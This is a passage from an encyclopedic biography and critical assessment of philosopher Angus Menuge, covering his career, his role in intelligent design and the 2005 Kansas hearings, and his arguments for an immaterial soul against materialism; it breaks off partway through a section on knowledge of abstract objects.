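# Angus Menuge, philosopher of mind at Concordia University Wisconsin

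## Education, posts at Concordia and work for Christian philosophy

Angus Menuge is a British-born philosopher of mind at Concordia University Wisconsin, a Lutheran university in Mequon, and a former president of the Evangelical Philosophical Society. For more than twenty years he has argued that no purely physical account of a human being can explain reasoning. His name comes up in debates about AI because in December 2025 he extended this argument to large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. He concluded that they lack five powers of the human soul.

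Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that everything about a person, including the mind, consists of or depends wholly on physical things. Substance dualism is the view that a person is or has an immaterial soul distinct from the body. Intentionality is a thought's property of being about something, as the belief that Paris is in France is about Paris. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a form of computation the brain performs. Menuge opposes that theory as one version of a larger error. In Intelligent Design the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), a podcast interview, he described his main target as any materialism on which people are "nothing but an arrangement of physical parts".

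### Warwick, Madison and Mequon

Menuge grew up in England and took a first-class honours degree in philosophy at the University of Warwick in 1985. He then earned a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1989) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to the faculty page of Concordia University Wisconsin. Neither that page nor the university's catalogue gives the title or subject of his doctoral thesis. In the 2026 interview, Menuge said that his early research compared the mind to machines and examined mechanism, the view that human beings are organic machines, but he did not say whether he was referring to his thesis.

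In 2003 Menuge earned a third qualification, a diploma in Christian apologetics (the reasoned defence of Christian belief), from the International Academy of Apologetics, Evangelism and Human Rights in Strasbourg. Concordia's page lists the diploma's subject as "critique of materialism", which is also the theme of his 2004 book *Agents Under Fire*. He became an American citizen in 2005, according to the Evangelical Philosophical Society's blog.

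Menuge started at Concordia in 1991 according to the faculty page, or in 1992 according to *Faculty*, the staff list in Concordia University Wisconsin's catalogue. In 2026 he spoke of 35 years at the university, which fits the earlier date. Both Concordia sources list him as professor and chair of philosophy. KFUO's *Science and Christian Theology*, a radio programme page, lists him as professor of philosophy and computer science, but neither Concordia source mentions computer science, and his three university degrees are all in philosophy. Readers who know him from the AI debate can expect a philosopher's argument about what words such as "understanding" mean.

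His faculty page lists philosophy of mind and philosophy of law as his research interests, and Christian apologetics and modern philosophy as his teaching interests. He has recently spoken to both academic and church audiences. In 2023 he read a paper, "Consciousness, Love, and the Trinity", to the Evangelical Philosophical Society in San Antonio and gave lectures on Lutheran social ethics in Mankato, Minnesota. In 2024, before the paper on language models appeared, he gave two keynote addresses to a conference of Minnesota pastors, "AI, Transhumanism, and Dignity" and "We are not Just Computers".

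### The Evangelical Philosophical Society

Much of Menuge's professional work outside Concordia has been with the Evangelical Philosophical Society, an association founded in 1974 for professional Christian philosophers who want to serve both the academy and the church. The society also admits interested laypeople as associate members, according to the page for its journal, *Philosophia Christi*. It holds its annual meeting alongside those of the Evangelical Theological Society and the main American bodies for religious and biblical studies, and runs sessions at meetings of the American Philosophical Association, the profession's secular body.

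Menuge was president of the Evangelical Philosophical Society from 2012 to 2018. The society referred to him as president in an October 2017 post about one of his books (Evangelical Philosophical Society, 2017). Undated biographies still in circulation, including FOCLOnline's *Angus Menuge*, describe him as the current president, but they are outdated. In December 2024, Oklahoma Baptist University's news service announced that Keith Hess, who teaches philosophy and apologetics at the university, was the society's new president (OBU, 2024).

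Menuge has published mainly in *Philosophia Christi*, the journal of a society he has led. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, lists eleven pieces by him there between 2003 and 2023, several of them introductions or short contributions to symposia. It also lists an early article, "The Scope of Observation", in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1995. Publishing in the society's journal doesn't show that his arguments are wrong, but the first readers of many of them already shared his religious premises, and a materialist referee might have challenged some steps more strongly.

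In "Onward Christian Philosophers", a short article of 2019, Menuge distinguished three ways in which Christian philosophers have dealt with naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. They can try to refute it directly, compare it systematically with a Christian view, or build a rival account good enough to attract people on its merits. He favoured work that brings Christian philosophers into closer dialogue with naturalists and builds mutual respect, and he saw the field moving that way. His own articles on the mind rely heavily on refutation, and he says in their titles and abstracts what materialism cannot explain, so his advice seems partly a change of course.

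"Causation, Creaturely and Divine" (2023), an article more constructive than critical, concerns God's action in the world. Menuge thinks a biblical view must avoid two extremes. One is occasionalism, the view that God is the only real cause, so that fire never burns anything and a thief never really takes anything. The other is the view that creatures act completely independently of God. The usual compromises are conservationism, on which God keeps creatures in existence while they produce their own effects, and concurrentism, on which God and the creature jointly produce each effect. Menuge argues that each contains something worth keeping but neither is fully adequate, and he is not satisfied with Leibniz's more elaborate answer either. The question matters for the rest of his work because there is little point in defending human free will against materialists if human beings are not real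 causes of what they do.

### The Missouri Synod's report on science

Menuge's most widely distributed work for the church is *In Christ All Things Hold Together: The Intersection of Science and Christian Theology*, a 139-page report that does not carry his name. It was issued by the Commission on Theology and Church Relations, which prepares doctrinal studies for the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod (LCMS), Concordia's parent denomination. The commission adopted the report in February 2015 and, as Isenhower reported in the synod's newspaper that May, mailed it to every congregation and every church worker on the synod's roster.

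The attribution to Menuge is still secure. FOCLOnline calls him the principal drafter. In *A Lifelong LCMS Member and the CTCR*, Sylwester, an emeritus professor of education at the University of Oregon, recounts asking the commission's executive director, Joel Lehenbauer, who wrote the document and being told that Menuge was the principal author. Lehenbauer also explained that authors and commission members can change while such documents are being developed. It would therefore be rash to treat every sentence as Menuge's own opinion, as Sylwester tends to do.

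In the report, the commission mainly opposes scientism, the claim that materialistic science is the only way to gain knowledge. It defends a modest empiricism, which holds that science is useful but limited and needs literature, philosophy and theology beside it. According to the introduction, metaphysics, religion and even traditional ethics would no longer count as knowledge if scientism were right. Lehenbauer said the report also had a positive aim, to recover science as a vocation. In Lutheran teaching, a vocation is any honest work through which a person serves God and neighbour, so a laboratory technician can have one just as a pastor can. Concordia Publishing House's *In Christ All Things Hold Together* repeats the commission's hope that the report will encourage more young people to take up scientific careers.

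Five chapters carry this out. The first lays theological foundations, including the old image of nature and the Bible as God's "two books". The second is a history of how scientists came to see their work as a profession rather than a calling, in which a large part is played by the attack on final causes (explanations of natural things by the purposes they serve). The other three cover the philosophical problems of scientism, the relation between biblical and scientific knowledge, and practical advice for students, teachers and researchers. The second and third chapters are recognisably a philosopher's work. Like Menuge's books on the mind, they oppose the view that the world has no purposes, which leaves no obvious room for agents who act for reasons.

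Some readers in the synod liked the report. The pastor Rickert (2015), in *In Christ All Things Hold Together*, praised its research and footnotes and gave it "two thumbs up". The most searching criticism came from George Murphy, a physicist and ordained minister whose review the theologian Becker (2016) summarised in *Murphy's Review of "In Christ All Things Hold Together"*. Murphy thought the attack on scientism generally sound and agreed that the doctrine of vocation can support scientific work, but he objected to the report's treatment of science. He found flaws in its account of intelligent design, the claim that a designing mind explains some features of nature better than undirected evolution does. He also thought the report showed a misunderstanding of methodological naturalism, the working rule that scientists look only for natural causes. His other complaint was that it supports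 creation in six days but offers a Missouri Synod geologist or astronomer no help with the mass of data pointing to a very old universe. Becker calls this the fatal flaw. He was not a neutral party, since the synod had removed him from its clergy roster in July 2015 in a dispute that partly concerned creation and evolution.

Murphy and Becker are right about the age of the earth. Several independent lines of evidence put it at about 4.5 billion years, and a report meant to draw young people into science needed to address that evidence. The mistake doesn't undermine the case against scientism, because someone can deny that science is the only source of knowledge and still accept everything geologists have established about rocks. But showing that scientism is false doesn't give anyone a reason to doubt a particular scientific result, and the report is weaker on this point.

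Sylwester argues that the report praises medical progress while rejecting the evolutionary principles on which, he says, all of it rests. That is too strong, since clean water and antiseptic surgery owed nothing to Darwin, but his point is reasonable for drug resistance and for viruses that change from year to year. His objection on education is stronger. The report advises teachers to "teach the controversy", a slogan familiar from the intelligent design movement, and uses climate change as its example, on the ground that pupils learn the "fallibility and limitations of scientific claims". Sylwester replies that the discussion dwells on a small number of deniers and leaves out most of the findings on warming. Such a lesson would be a poor way to teach critical thinking, because it would give pupils the impression that experts disagree where they mostly agree.

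Sylwester and Becker also suspected, without proof, that the commission had not consulted the scientists at the synod's own universities. Lehenbauer had not mentioned any such scientists to Sylwester, and Becker wrote only that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked the leading ones.

### Books on Lewis, vocation and rights

Vocation was already a theme of Menuge's work before 2015. It runs through the collections he has edited outside the philosophy of mind, which began with one on C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer. *C. S. Lewis: Lightbearer in the Shadowlands* (Crossway, 1997) deals with Lewis as an evangelist who set out to make Christian belief persuasive to non-Christians. *Christ and Culture in Dialogue*, also from the late 1990s, takes up how Christians should live within a culture they only partly share. Menuge has continued to write about Lewis, and his chapter in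 a Routledge companion discusses the "existential arguments" of *The Pilgrim's Regress*, Lewis's allegory of a journey to faith. He has also adopted the argument that materialism undermines trust in reasoning, of which Lewis was an early proponent.

The direct forerunner of the church report is *Reading God's World: The Scientific Vocation* (Menuge 2004), a collection from Concordia Publishing House. Its contributors ask how science became a calling for Christians and whether it can still be one. Several answer with history. Peter Harrison writes on early modern naturalists who thought of themselves as priests of the book of nature, Peter Barker on Lutheran contributions to astronomy, and Edward Davis on the chemist Robert Boyle. Menuge's own chapter is "Interpreters of the Book of Nature", and the book of nature is also one of the "two books" in the church report eleven years later. Nancy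 Pearcey, a well-known advocate of intelligent design, wrote the opening chapter. Menuge then edited *Learning at the Foot of the Cross* (Concordia University Press, 2011) with Joel Heck, on education and the purpose of a Lutheran university.

From 2013 Menuge's books are about law. *Legitimizing Human Rights* (Ashgate, 2013) examines what, if anything, justifies the claim that people have rights simply because they are human. *Religious Liberty and the Law* (Routledge, 2017) focuses on a single right and includes work by practising lawyers as well as philosophers. According to the publisher's description, which the Evangelical Philosophical Society reprinted, the contributors analyse the concept of religious liberty and then test proposals for resolving conflicts against cases from Brazil, India, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and Canada. The subtitle, *Theistic and Non-Theistic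 Perspectives*, distinguishes it from the books written for the church.

Any such right rests on the idea of human dignity, the subject of Barry Bussey and Menuge's two-volume *Inherence of Human Dignity* (Anthem Press, 2021). The second, more practical volume discusses whether dignity can serve as a foundation for law, how courts should balance religious liberty against freedom of expression, and how far they can rule on religious claims made by corporate bodies. Bussey and Menuge later edited *Conscience and Rights* (2024), and in 2023 Menuge and D. Miller wrote an article for a Canadian law review on when a government may override rights of conscience.

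Menuge explains his own view of the basis of human dignity most clearly in a journal article, "The Illusions of Techno-Anthropology" (2022), which contrasts two accounts of human value. On the substance view, a human being has value because of properties essential to every human being, while on the functionalist view, value depends on functional properties that a human being may have or lack. The dispute directly affects the abortion debate, since many defenders of the functionalist view hold that ending a human life is sometimes permissible, and many opponents of abortion hold the substance view.

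Menuge gives three reasons for rejecting functionalism about value. The first is that it cannot ground intrinsic qualities. If my worth depends on something I can lose while remaining the same individual, it is odd to call that worth intrinsic to me. Another reason concerns people whose abilities technology has enhanced. Functions come in degrees, so a value that tracked them closely would seem to rise with every improvement, and an enhanced person would then be worth more than an ordinary one. A functionalist can answer that everyone above a certain threshold counts equally. This avoids ranking enhanced people above unenhanced ones, but it does not protect those below the threshold, whose standing was the original issue in the abortion debate. The substance view does protect them, but its defenders then have to say which property an embryo shares with an adult and why having it confers worth.

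## Agents Under Fire and the intelligent design movement

Menuge made his main case against materialism in *Agents Under Fire: Materialism and the Rationality of Science*, which Rowman & Littlefield published in 2004. The book concerns agents, individuals who have goals and act for reasons. In a shorter statement of the argument for the North American Mission Board, a Southern Baptist agency, Menuge gives the example of Hans from Wisconsin, who puts a ladder under his roof because he believes his gutters are clogged and wants to save them from ice damage. Scientists are also agents, because they have reasons for designing experiments, analysing data and drawing conclusions. Menuge argues that if materialism rules out agents, it also rules out science, so materialists lose the authority they most often appeal to.

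Menuge gives materialists two options. Strong agent reductionism denies that agents exist, while weak agent reductionism accepts them but explains them by physical processes that have no goals or reasons. Luke Nix reports in his chapter-by-chapter summary, *Book Review* (Apologetics 315, 2013), that Menuge thinks scientific materialists have no other options.

### The case against the two kinds of materialist

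Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, take the strong position. They regard everyday talk of beliefs and desires ("folk psychology") as an outdated theory, and expect descriptions of neural activity to replace it. Menuge makes four objections. First, neural patterns explain particular movements but don't explain what different actions have in common. A wave, a hug and a card need different patterns in the brain, but all are greetings because the person intends to greet someone. Second, neural activity is impersonal, so a description of it leaves out anyone's point of view. Third, calling the point of view an illusion doesn't help, since only something with a point of view can have illusions. Fourth, if folk psychology turned out to be mistaken, that would be a reason to correct it rather than abandon it. People once thought weight was a fixed property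 of a body, and they still believed that bodies have weight after physicists found that it varies with gravity.

Menuge's last objection is that the position is incoherent. Someone who rejects one theory and accepts another for good reasons has beliefs, so the Churchlands cannot describe their proposal without the vocabulary they want to abolish. Paul Churchland had answered this charge in 1981 with a comparison to vitalism, the old doctrine that a special spirit keeps bodies alive. A vitalist might have said that anyone who denies the spirit must be dead and therefore can't mean what he says, which plainly assumes the point at issue. The comparison shows that Menuge has not found a formal contradiction in the Churchlands' position. But his objection still has force, because nobody has yet said what having a reason is without mentioning beliefs, whereas biologists can now say what being alive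 is without mentioning a spirit.

Most materialists agree with Menuge that beliefs are real. Daniel Dennett, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, the three he names, all try to show how physical things could come to have them. Materialists often use functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature cry out or pull away. Menuge replies with a dilemma. If a function is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, a computer with a large database could answer questions about baseball by matching the form of symbols, and it would count as understanding baseball without having any baseball concepts. If a function is a contribution to a goal, then there are goals in nature, and materialism as Menuge defines it is false.

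Dennett hopes to derive purposes from natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature. Menuge replies that Dennett uses the name in two senses. In the first, it means natural selection, which Menuge thinks cannot explain intentionality because it has no goals and works only on past performance. In the second, it means an agent that really makes choices. Menuge argues that such an agent could explain intentionality, but that a materialist cannot believe in one.

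That criticism of the metaphor is fair, but a materialist does not need the metaphor. On Dretske's account, some state of an animal's brain regularly indicates food, and through learning it comes to control the animal's behaviour because it indicates food. This history makes the state about food without any foresight. Functions can therefore be more than mappings without any goal-directed force in nature, so Menuge's dilemma fails as it stands, though a narrower version survives. Selection shaped the frog's eye and brain for catching flies, but equally for catching small dark moving things, and it is hard to see how this history could determine which of the two the frog's perception is about.

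Menuge concludes from the failure of both positions that we should reject materialism and accept traditional theism, but theism does not follow from their failure. James Barham, a doctoral student in history and philosophy who testified alongside Menuge at the 2005 Kansas hearings on school science, held that purpose in living things is real but expected to find its source inside nature. According to the transcript in TalkOrigins Archive's *Kansas Evolution Hearings*, he saw no need to infer a mind outside the universe.

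### From the mousetrap to the mind

Both kinds of materialist assume that evolution could produce a brain that thinks, or appears to. Menuge disputes this with an idea from the biochemist Michael Behe, who calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when it loses any one of them, as a mousetrap does without its spring. Behe argued that natural selection could not build such systems step by step, because the unfinished versions would be useless and so would not be selected. In his fourth chapter, Menuge considers a series of replies to this argument and rejects them all.

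The fifth chapter extends the idea to psychology. In its sales description of *Agents Under Fire*, Stand to Reason names Richard Dawkins, Dennett and Steven Pinker as the targets and says that their Darwinian psychology cannot explain the integration and unity of rational thought. Some evolutionary accounts explain the mind by genes alone, others by genes together with memes, ideas that spread as people copy them. Menuge argues that on either account there is no self, and that reasoning needs one. If one person believes that all metals conduct electricity and another believes that copper is a metal, neither can conclude from that belief alone that copper conducts electricity. One thinker has to hold both beliefs. Replacing the self with a committee of smaller selves does not solve the problem, because something must still combine their points of view into one experience. Menuge returned to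 the subject in 2008 in "Intelligent Design, Darwinism, and Psychological Unity", which the Evangelical Philosophical Society lists in issue 10:1 of *Philosophia Christi*.

Biologists have a good general answer to Behe. A part may have done a different job before it joined the present system, and a part that began as a small improvement can become indispensable once other parts change. So a system that now needs all its parts may have had working ancestors. The same answer applies to minds, because mental unity seems to come in degrees. When surgeons have cut the fibres joining the two halves of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, each half has responded in some laboratory tests as if it had no access to what the other had seen. Many animals combine perception and desire well enough to hunt, though they show little sign of abstract reasoning. Selection could have worked on stages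 like these. Menuge is still right that one subject has to hold the premises of an inference together, but this is a point about what thinking is, and the mousetrap comparison does not strengthen it.

### The argument from reason

The sixth chapter is about whether we could trust our minds if unguided evolution had produced them. Menuge draws on two earlier writers. One of them, C. S. Lewis, argued in *Miracles* (1947) that if materialism were true, "scientific reasoning itself could not be trusted", as InterVarsity Press puts it on its page for *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea*, Victor Reppert's defence of the argument. According to a review of Reppert's book, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe challenged Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club in 1948, and he revised *Miracles* for its 1960 edition. Her main point was that a belief with purely physical causes might still be well grounded, because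 what caused a person to hold a belief is a separate question from whether there are good grounds for it.

Alvin Plantinga, the second writer, avoids some of this trouble by arguing from probability. He holds that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the chance that our minds are reliable is low, or at best unknown. In Menuge's hands the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, undirected evolution produced our minds.
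2. Evolution rewards useful behaviour, and it rewards true beliefs only so far as they make behaviour more useful.
3. For any situation there is one correct account and many incorrect ones, and a good number of the incorrect ones are useful enough to live by.
4. So, if materialism is true, our minds probably supply us with useful beliefs that are often false.
5. A person who accepts this has no ground to trust reasoning.
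6. The case for materialism, including the scientific case, depends on reasoning.
7. So a materialist has no ground to trust the case for materialism.

The conclusion is that nobody can rationally hold materialism, not that materialism is false. This is still damaging for people who hold it on scientific grounds.

The main objection to the fourth step is that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true, because a false belief, such as one about where a cliff ends, can kill an animal before it breeds. Menuge replied in "Beyond Skinnerian Creatures", an article in *Philosophia Christi* 5:1 that shares its main title with the book's sixth chapter. Dennett uses "Skinnerian creatures", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, for animals that learn by trial and reward. Such an animal needs to behave in the right way, whether or not its beliefs are true. According to Apologetics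 315's summary of the chapter, Menuge argues that history is full of false theories that worked, and that because workable falsehoods far outnumber the truth, selection was much more likely to settle on one of them. He also argues that naturalistic accounts of the mind leave thought and behaviour independent of each other, so selection on behaviour could not separate true thoughts from false ones.

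This reply is weak because it counts beliefs one at a time, whereas selection shapes general ways of forming beliefs, such as eyesight and memory, which have to work in thousands of different situations. Plantinga imagines an early human who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to do it is to run away. That works once, but a mind that regularly made such mistakes would have to be lucky each time, unlike one that kept track of what tigers do. The false theories that worked were also mostly right about the things people used them for. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe, but astronomers could use his tables to find Mars fairly accurately.

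Most materialists answer the claim that thought and behaviour are disconnected by saying that a belief is a brain state and moves the body as other brain states do. Menuge can still ask whether the belief moves the body because of what it is about or only because of its chemistry, which is the problem Dretske was trying to solve.

Menuge's argument is stronger for beliefs that never mattered to survival, such as materialism. Holding the right theory of mind didn't help anyone's ancestors have more children. A materialist has to say that people reach such theories by extending abilities that proved reliable in practical matters, and by checking one another's results. That seems a reasonable answer, but it also gives materialists a reason to be less confident about metaphysics than about practical matters.

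*Agents Under Fire* pleased readers who already shared its outlook. The reviewer for Apologetics 315 accepted the whole argument, including the part about irreducible complexity, and complained only about the book's price and difficulty, warning that newcomers to philosophy "would likely be lost within the first couple pages". An unsigned notice on the website Afterall called it "arguably the most comprehensive critique of naturalism yet to appear". DePoe and McGlothlin (2009) reviewed it together with Reppert's book on Lewis in *Faith and Philosophy*, the journal of the Society of Christian Philosophers. The pairing makes sense because the argument from reason has lasted better than the biology.

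### Intelligent design and the Discovery Institute

The main organisation behind intelligent design is the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that also runs a press and a centre on artificial intelligence. Barbara Forrest, a philosopher and one of the movement's leading critics, quotes the institute's wish "to defeat scientific materialism" and argues that it means to use the public schools to do it. Scientific societies have rejected intelligent design as science. In 2005 the head of the American Geophysical Union said that faith-based ideas such as intelligent design "should not be confused with science". That December a federal judge ruled against the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, which had tried to bring an intelligent design textbook into its schools. The judge found that intelligent design is not science and that scientists had refuted Behe's claim about irreducible complexity.

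Menuge's philosophy of mind leads him to the opposite view. He reasons that if human agency cannot be reduced to undirected causes, then directed causes are part of nature, and only evidence can settle whether they operate elsewhere. He calls intelligent design "manifestly a legitimate scientific research program". But the existence of human designers doesn't give us a way to detect other kinds. Archaeologists recognise a flint tool because they know much about what people want and what their hands can do. Advocates of intelligent design usually decline to say who the designer is or how it works, so they have no comparable knowledge.

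### Testimony in Kansas

In 2000 Menuge's university, Concordia, hosted a conference for leading proponents of intelligent design and some of their best critics. The Cambridge University Press collection *Debating Design* (2004) grew out of it. Both Menuge and Barham, a contributor to the volume, told the Kansas board about this in 2005.

The Kansas hearings arose from a dispute over the state's science standards. A committee of twenty-six had drafted new ones, and eight of its members submitted a minority report asking for more criticism of evolution and a different definition of science. Three members of the state board of education held hearings in Topeka that May. National and state science groups stayed away because they thought the hearings were rigged, according to Today's *Evolution hearings end on bitter note*. Cavanagh (2005) reported in *Kansas Hearings Draw Media, But Few Protesters*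 that the boycotting scientists handed out fliers one floor below the hearing room.

Menuge testified for the minority on 7 May, and the TalkOrigins Archive has the full transcript. He criticised methodological naturalism, the rule under which, he said, scientists should "proceed as if philosophical naturalism is true". The draft did not use the term, but he found the idea in its description of science as a search for natural explanations. He said that the rule makes it impossible to test the Darwinian claim that design in nature is an illusion, since it excludes in advance any evidence that some of the design is real. He compared this to Enron publishing only its good financial news. He argued that the rule also limits competing explanations, so that a Darwinian victory resembles winning a footrace against nobody, and that it favours non-theistic religions. He counted secular humanism among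 these, citing a 1987 decision by a federal court in Alabama, which an appeals court had reversed within months.

Comparing the rule to Enron is unfair, because Enron hid figures that it had. Scientists who look for natural causes are not hiding results about supernatural ones, and they publish evidence against particular evolutionary explanations.

Pedro Irigonegaray, the lawyer defending the draft, began his cross-examination by asking how old the earth is. "I don't know. And that's my final answer," Menuge replied, and when pressed he said he had no opinion. He rejected common descent "as defined by neo-Darwinism" and doubted that human beings descend from earlier hominids. Irigonegaray then asked about the many Christian scientists who see no conflict between methodological naturalism and their faith. Menuge said some of them might be confused, but that friends of his held the view and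 he did not think they were bad or stupid.

Menuge explained his silence on the age of the earth by saying that inference to the best explanation, which the historical sciences rely on, is much less certain than other scientific reasoning. That is hard to accept in this case, because the earth's age is calculated from measured rates of radioactive decay in many different minerals. Stephen Meyer of the Discovery Institute, a critic of Darwinism who testified just before him, had put the earth's age at 4.6 billion years. The board adopted standards critical of evolution that November, and a newly elected board withdrew them in 2007.

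### The *New Scientist* article

In October 2008, in a *New Scientist* article about creationists turning their attention to the brain, Amanda Gefter reported that Menuge had received money from the Discovery Institute for *Agents Under Fire* and had testified in favour of teaching intelligent design in state schools. The Evangelical Philosophical Society published his response the next day. Mindful Hack's *New Scientist* (2008), a post on a blog hostile to Gefter's article, quotes it. Menuge confirmed that the institute had supported his research for the book but denied that the support was part of any programme in "non-materialist neuroscience", a field he said he became interested in only later.

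He also denied having testified for the teaching of intelligent design, and the transcript supports this. He wanted students to hear the evidence for and against Darwinism, and he approved of standards that neither required nor forbade discussion of the dispute. In 2008 he added that the Kansas witnesses had "insisted" that intelligent design was not yet developed enough for the classroom. But he did not say this in his own spoken testimony, where he told the board that intelligent design provides scientific criteria for detecting design.

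Gefter's critics and supporters were arguing about more than Menuge's funding. The neurologist Steven Novella, in The NESS's *Reports of the Demise of Materialism Are Premature* (2008), agreed with her that the denial of materialist neuroscience was a new form of creationism and part of a larger strategy. The institute's money gives readers a reason to check the book's claims about biology carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument from reason is sound.

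In the part of his reply to the article reproduced as *Angus Menuge on Inference to the Best Explanation*, Menuge wrote that scientists should always infer the best current explanation of the evidence, and that the best evidence now shows consciousness to be irreducible to the physical. He accused Patricia Churchland of "promissory materialism", Karl Popper's phrase for relying on a materialist explanation that nobody has yet produced. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats future success as certain. But three years earlier, Menuge had said he had no opinion about the age of the earth because inference to the best explanation is uncertain. By the standard he applied to Churchland, he should have given the Kansas board the geologists' figure.

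## Articles and anthologies in defence of the soul

In an interview posted by Apologetics 315 in January 2014, *Angus Menuge Interview Transcript*, Menuge called *Agents Under Fire* (2004) "a critique book" and said he was writing another book to make his positive case. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), he listed *Agents Under Fire*, two journal articles and a chapter as the places where he had argued for an immaterial soul, so his positive case has appeared across several publications.

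Menuge's move from criticism to defence included a new version of the argument from reason, published in *Philosophia Christi* 13:1. He calls this version ontological because it concerns what a mind must be like to reason at all. As in *Agents Under Fire*, he argues that a single thinker must hold all the premises. That thinker must also last long enough to draw the conclusion and have "active power", the ability to change the physical world instead of passing on the effects of earlier causes. Menuge thinks a brain meets none of these requirements, because it is a collection of parallel processes in constant flux, and he concludes that reasoning requires a soul. But a whole can do what none of its parts can. An animal walks although none of its cells does, and a materialist can say that a brain combines premises although no neuron does.

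### A soul present in the whole body

Menuge prefers Augustine's view of the soul to Descartes's view that it has no location. Augustine held that the whole soul is present in every part of the body that has sensation. In Mind Matters' *How Would Angus Menuge Resolve the Mind–Body Problem?* (2021), Menuge compared this to the belief that God is present everywhere without taking up room as a physical object does. On this view, a hand contains the whole soul, though it contains only some of the person's blood.

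Menuge uses the soul to explain several things. Wherever a pin pricks a person, they report "I am in pain", and the "I" is always the same. Different parts of the brain process an apple's colour and shape, yet one subject sees one apple. Menuge thinks that free will needs something with its own causal powers, and that no arrangement of physical parts has such powers. He also thinks the soul makes a human body one organism and keeps it the same organism over the years as its matter changes.

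Aristotle and Aquinas held that the soul is the form of the human body, which makes the body's matter a living human being, and that a person is the combination of form and matter. Menuge holds instead that the soul is a substance in its own right, though one suited to life in a body.

To explain how soul and body affect each other, Menuge draws on what he calls his "background in computers". He thinks a human being has an "automatic translation function". When someone decides to raise an arm, this function turns the decision into a detailed physical instruction, though the person knows nothing about the muscles involved. When someone stubs a toe, it turns nerve signals into a feeling of pain. This describes what happens but doesn't explain how. Menuge answers the demand for a mechanism with David Hume's point that nobody can deduce an effect from its cause, even when one billiard ball hits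 another.

Placing the soul in the body helps with a problem that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised for Descartes. If souls have no location, it is hard to explain why one soul's decision raises this arm and not a neighbour's. Menuge can say that each soul acts on the body it is in. But if a soul can share its space with a body, it could presumably also share it with a second soul, so he still has to explain why each body has only one soul.

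The evidence about sensation is less favourable to Augustine. A local anaesthetic in the arm stops the hand from hurting although the hand is still alive, and many amputees feel pain in a hand they no longer have. Both facts make sense if pain depends on the brain. Menuge can say that the soul needs working nerves to feel, but then the soul's presence in the hand explains nothing further. In his own account of the stubbed toe, signals travel to the brain before any pain occurs.

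Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who interviewed Menuge in Mind Matters' *From Physicalism to Idealism* (2023), cited experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet as support. Egnor said people felt a pinprick before their brains showed any change. This is wrong, because a signal from the skin reaches the cortex within a few hundredths of a second. The half-second in Libet's work was the time he thought the brain needed to produce awareness.

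In the same interview, Menuge argued that patients with surgically divided brains remain single subjects, since they can still ride a bicycle or play the piano. But the operation leaves lower connections between the halves intact, so a materialist can explain this coordination too. Menuge cited the philosopher Tim Bayne on these patients, but Bayne does not conclude that dualism is true. Bayne wrote the reply to the argument from the unity of consciousness in an anthology that Menuge co-edited.

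### Can the mind move the body?

If an immaterial soul raises an arm, some physical events have causes that are not physical. Most materialists deny this because they believe the physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical events have complete physical causes. David Papineau, a British philosopher, built an argument for materialism on this principle, which *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out roughly as follows:

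1. Every physical event has a complete physical cause.
2. Mental events have physical effects, as when thirst makes someone reach for a glass.
3. These effects don't generally have two separate complete causes, like a window that two bricks hit at once.
4. So mental events are physical events.

Papineau called closure "the crucial premise" in the reasoning that made physicalism popular in the twentieth century, as Garcia (2013) notes. Menuge attacked closure in "Is Downward Causation Possible?", a 2009 article in *Philosophia Christi*. "Downward causation" means the mind's action on physical things. In the abstract of a conference version in *2008 EPS Papers (Menuge)*, Menuge (2008) replied to his opponents that there is no good reason to believe in closure, that natural laws, properly understood, allow for mental causes, and that recent neuroscience strongly supports such causes.

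The reply about laws is sound. Nobody breaks the law of gravity by catching a falling ball, and a dualist can say that physical laws describe what happens when no mind intervenes. Menuge has support on closure from philosophers who work on causation. Defenders of closure usually appeal to the conservation of energy, but Gibb argues in *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum* that conservation doesn't establish closure without further assumptions. One is that a non-physical thing could affect a physical system only by changing or redistributing its energy or momentum. Dimitrijević (2019), in *Causal closure of the physical, mental causation, and physics*, goes further and finds physics neutral between physicalism and dualism.

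Still, "no good reason" is too strong. Physiologists have explained nerve impulses by the movement of charged particles across cell membranes, and they have found no neuron that needs a non-physical cause to fire. People accept most general claims about nature on this kind of evidence, though it isn't proof.

The neuroscience Menuge cites supports his argument much less than he needs it to. He relies partly on a 2002 experiment by Kevin Ochsner and colleagues, in which volunteers looked at disturbing pictures. When they reinterpreted the pictures in a neutral way instead of attending to their feelings, activity fell in brain regions associated with emotion. He also relies on the work of the psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz, who taught patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to recognise an urge and deliberately turn to something else. Schwartz reported detectable changes in their brains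 after ten weeks.

Both results show that mental effort accompanies changes in the brain, but someone who thinks effort is brain activity would expect that too. Ochsner's team even found a likely physical cause, a rise in prefrontal cortex activity as the volunteers reinterpreted the pictures. In his 2025 article, Menuge replies that no physical description of a brain implies that it is conscious or has goals. That is a serious difficulty for materialism, but it isn't evidence that a soul changed anyone's brain. For that, researchers would have to find a change without a sufficient physical cause. When a reader of the 2008 abstract asked for evidence, Menuge's list also included popular books such as *Love, Medicine and Miracles*, the surgeon Bernie Siegel's reflections on exceptional patients. Such books are much weaker support than controlled experiments.

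The 2009 paper succeeds as a defence because it shows that physics doesn't rule out a soul that acts on the body, but it gives little reason to think such a soul exists.

### Knowledge of numbers and logic

"Knowledge of Abstracta", which Menuge published in *Philosophia Christi* in 2016, again concerns closure, but here he uses the principle against the materialists who accept it. Abstracta, or abstract objects, are things such as numbers and rules of inference, which have no place or date. The argument runs roughly like this:

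1. People know things about abstract objects, including rules of inference, algorithms and infinity.
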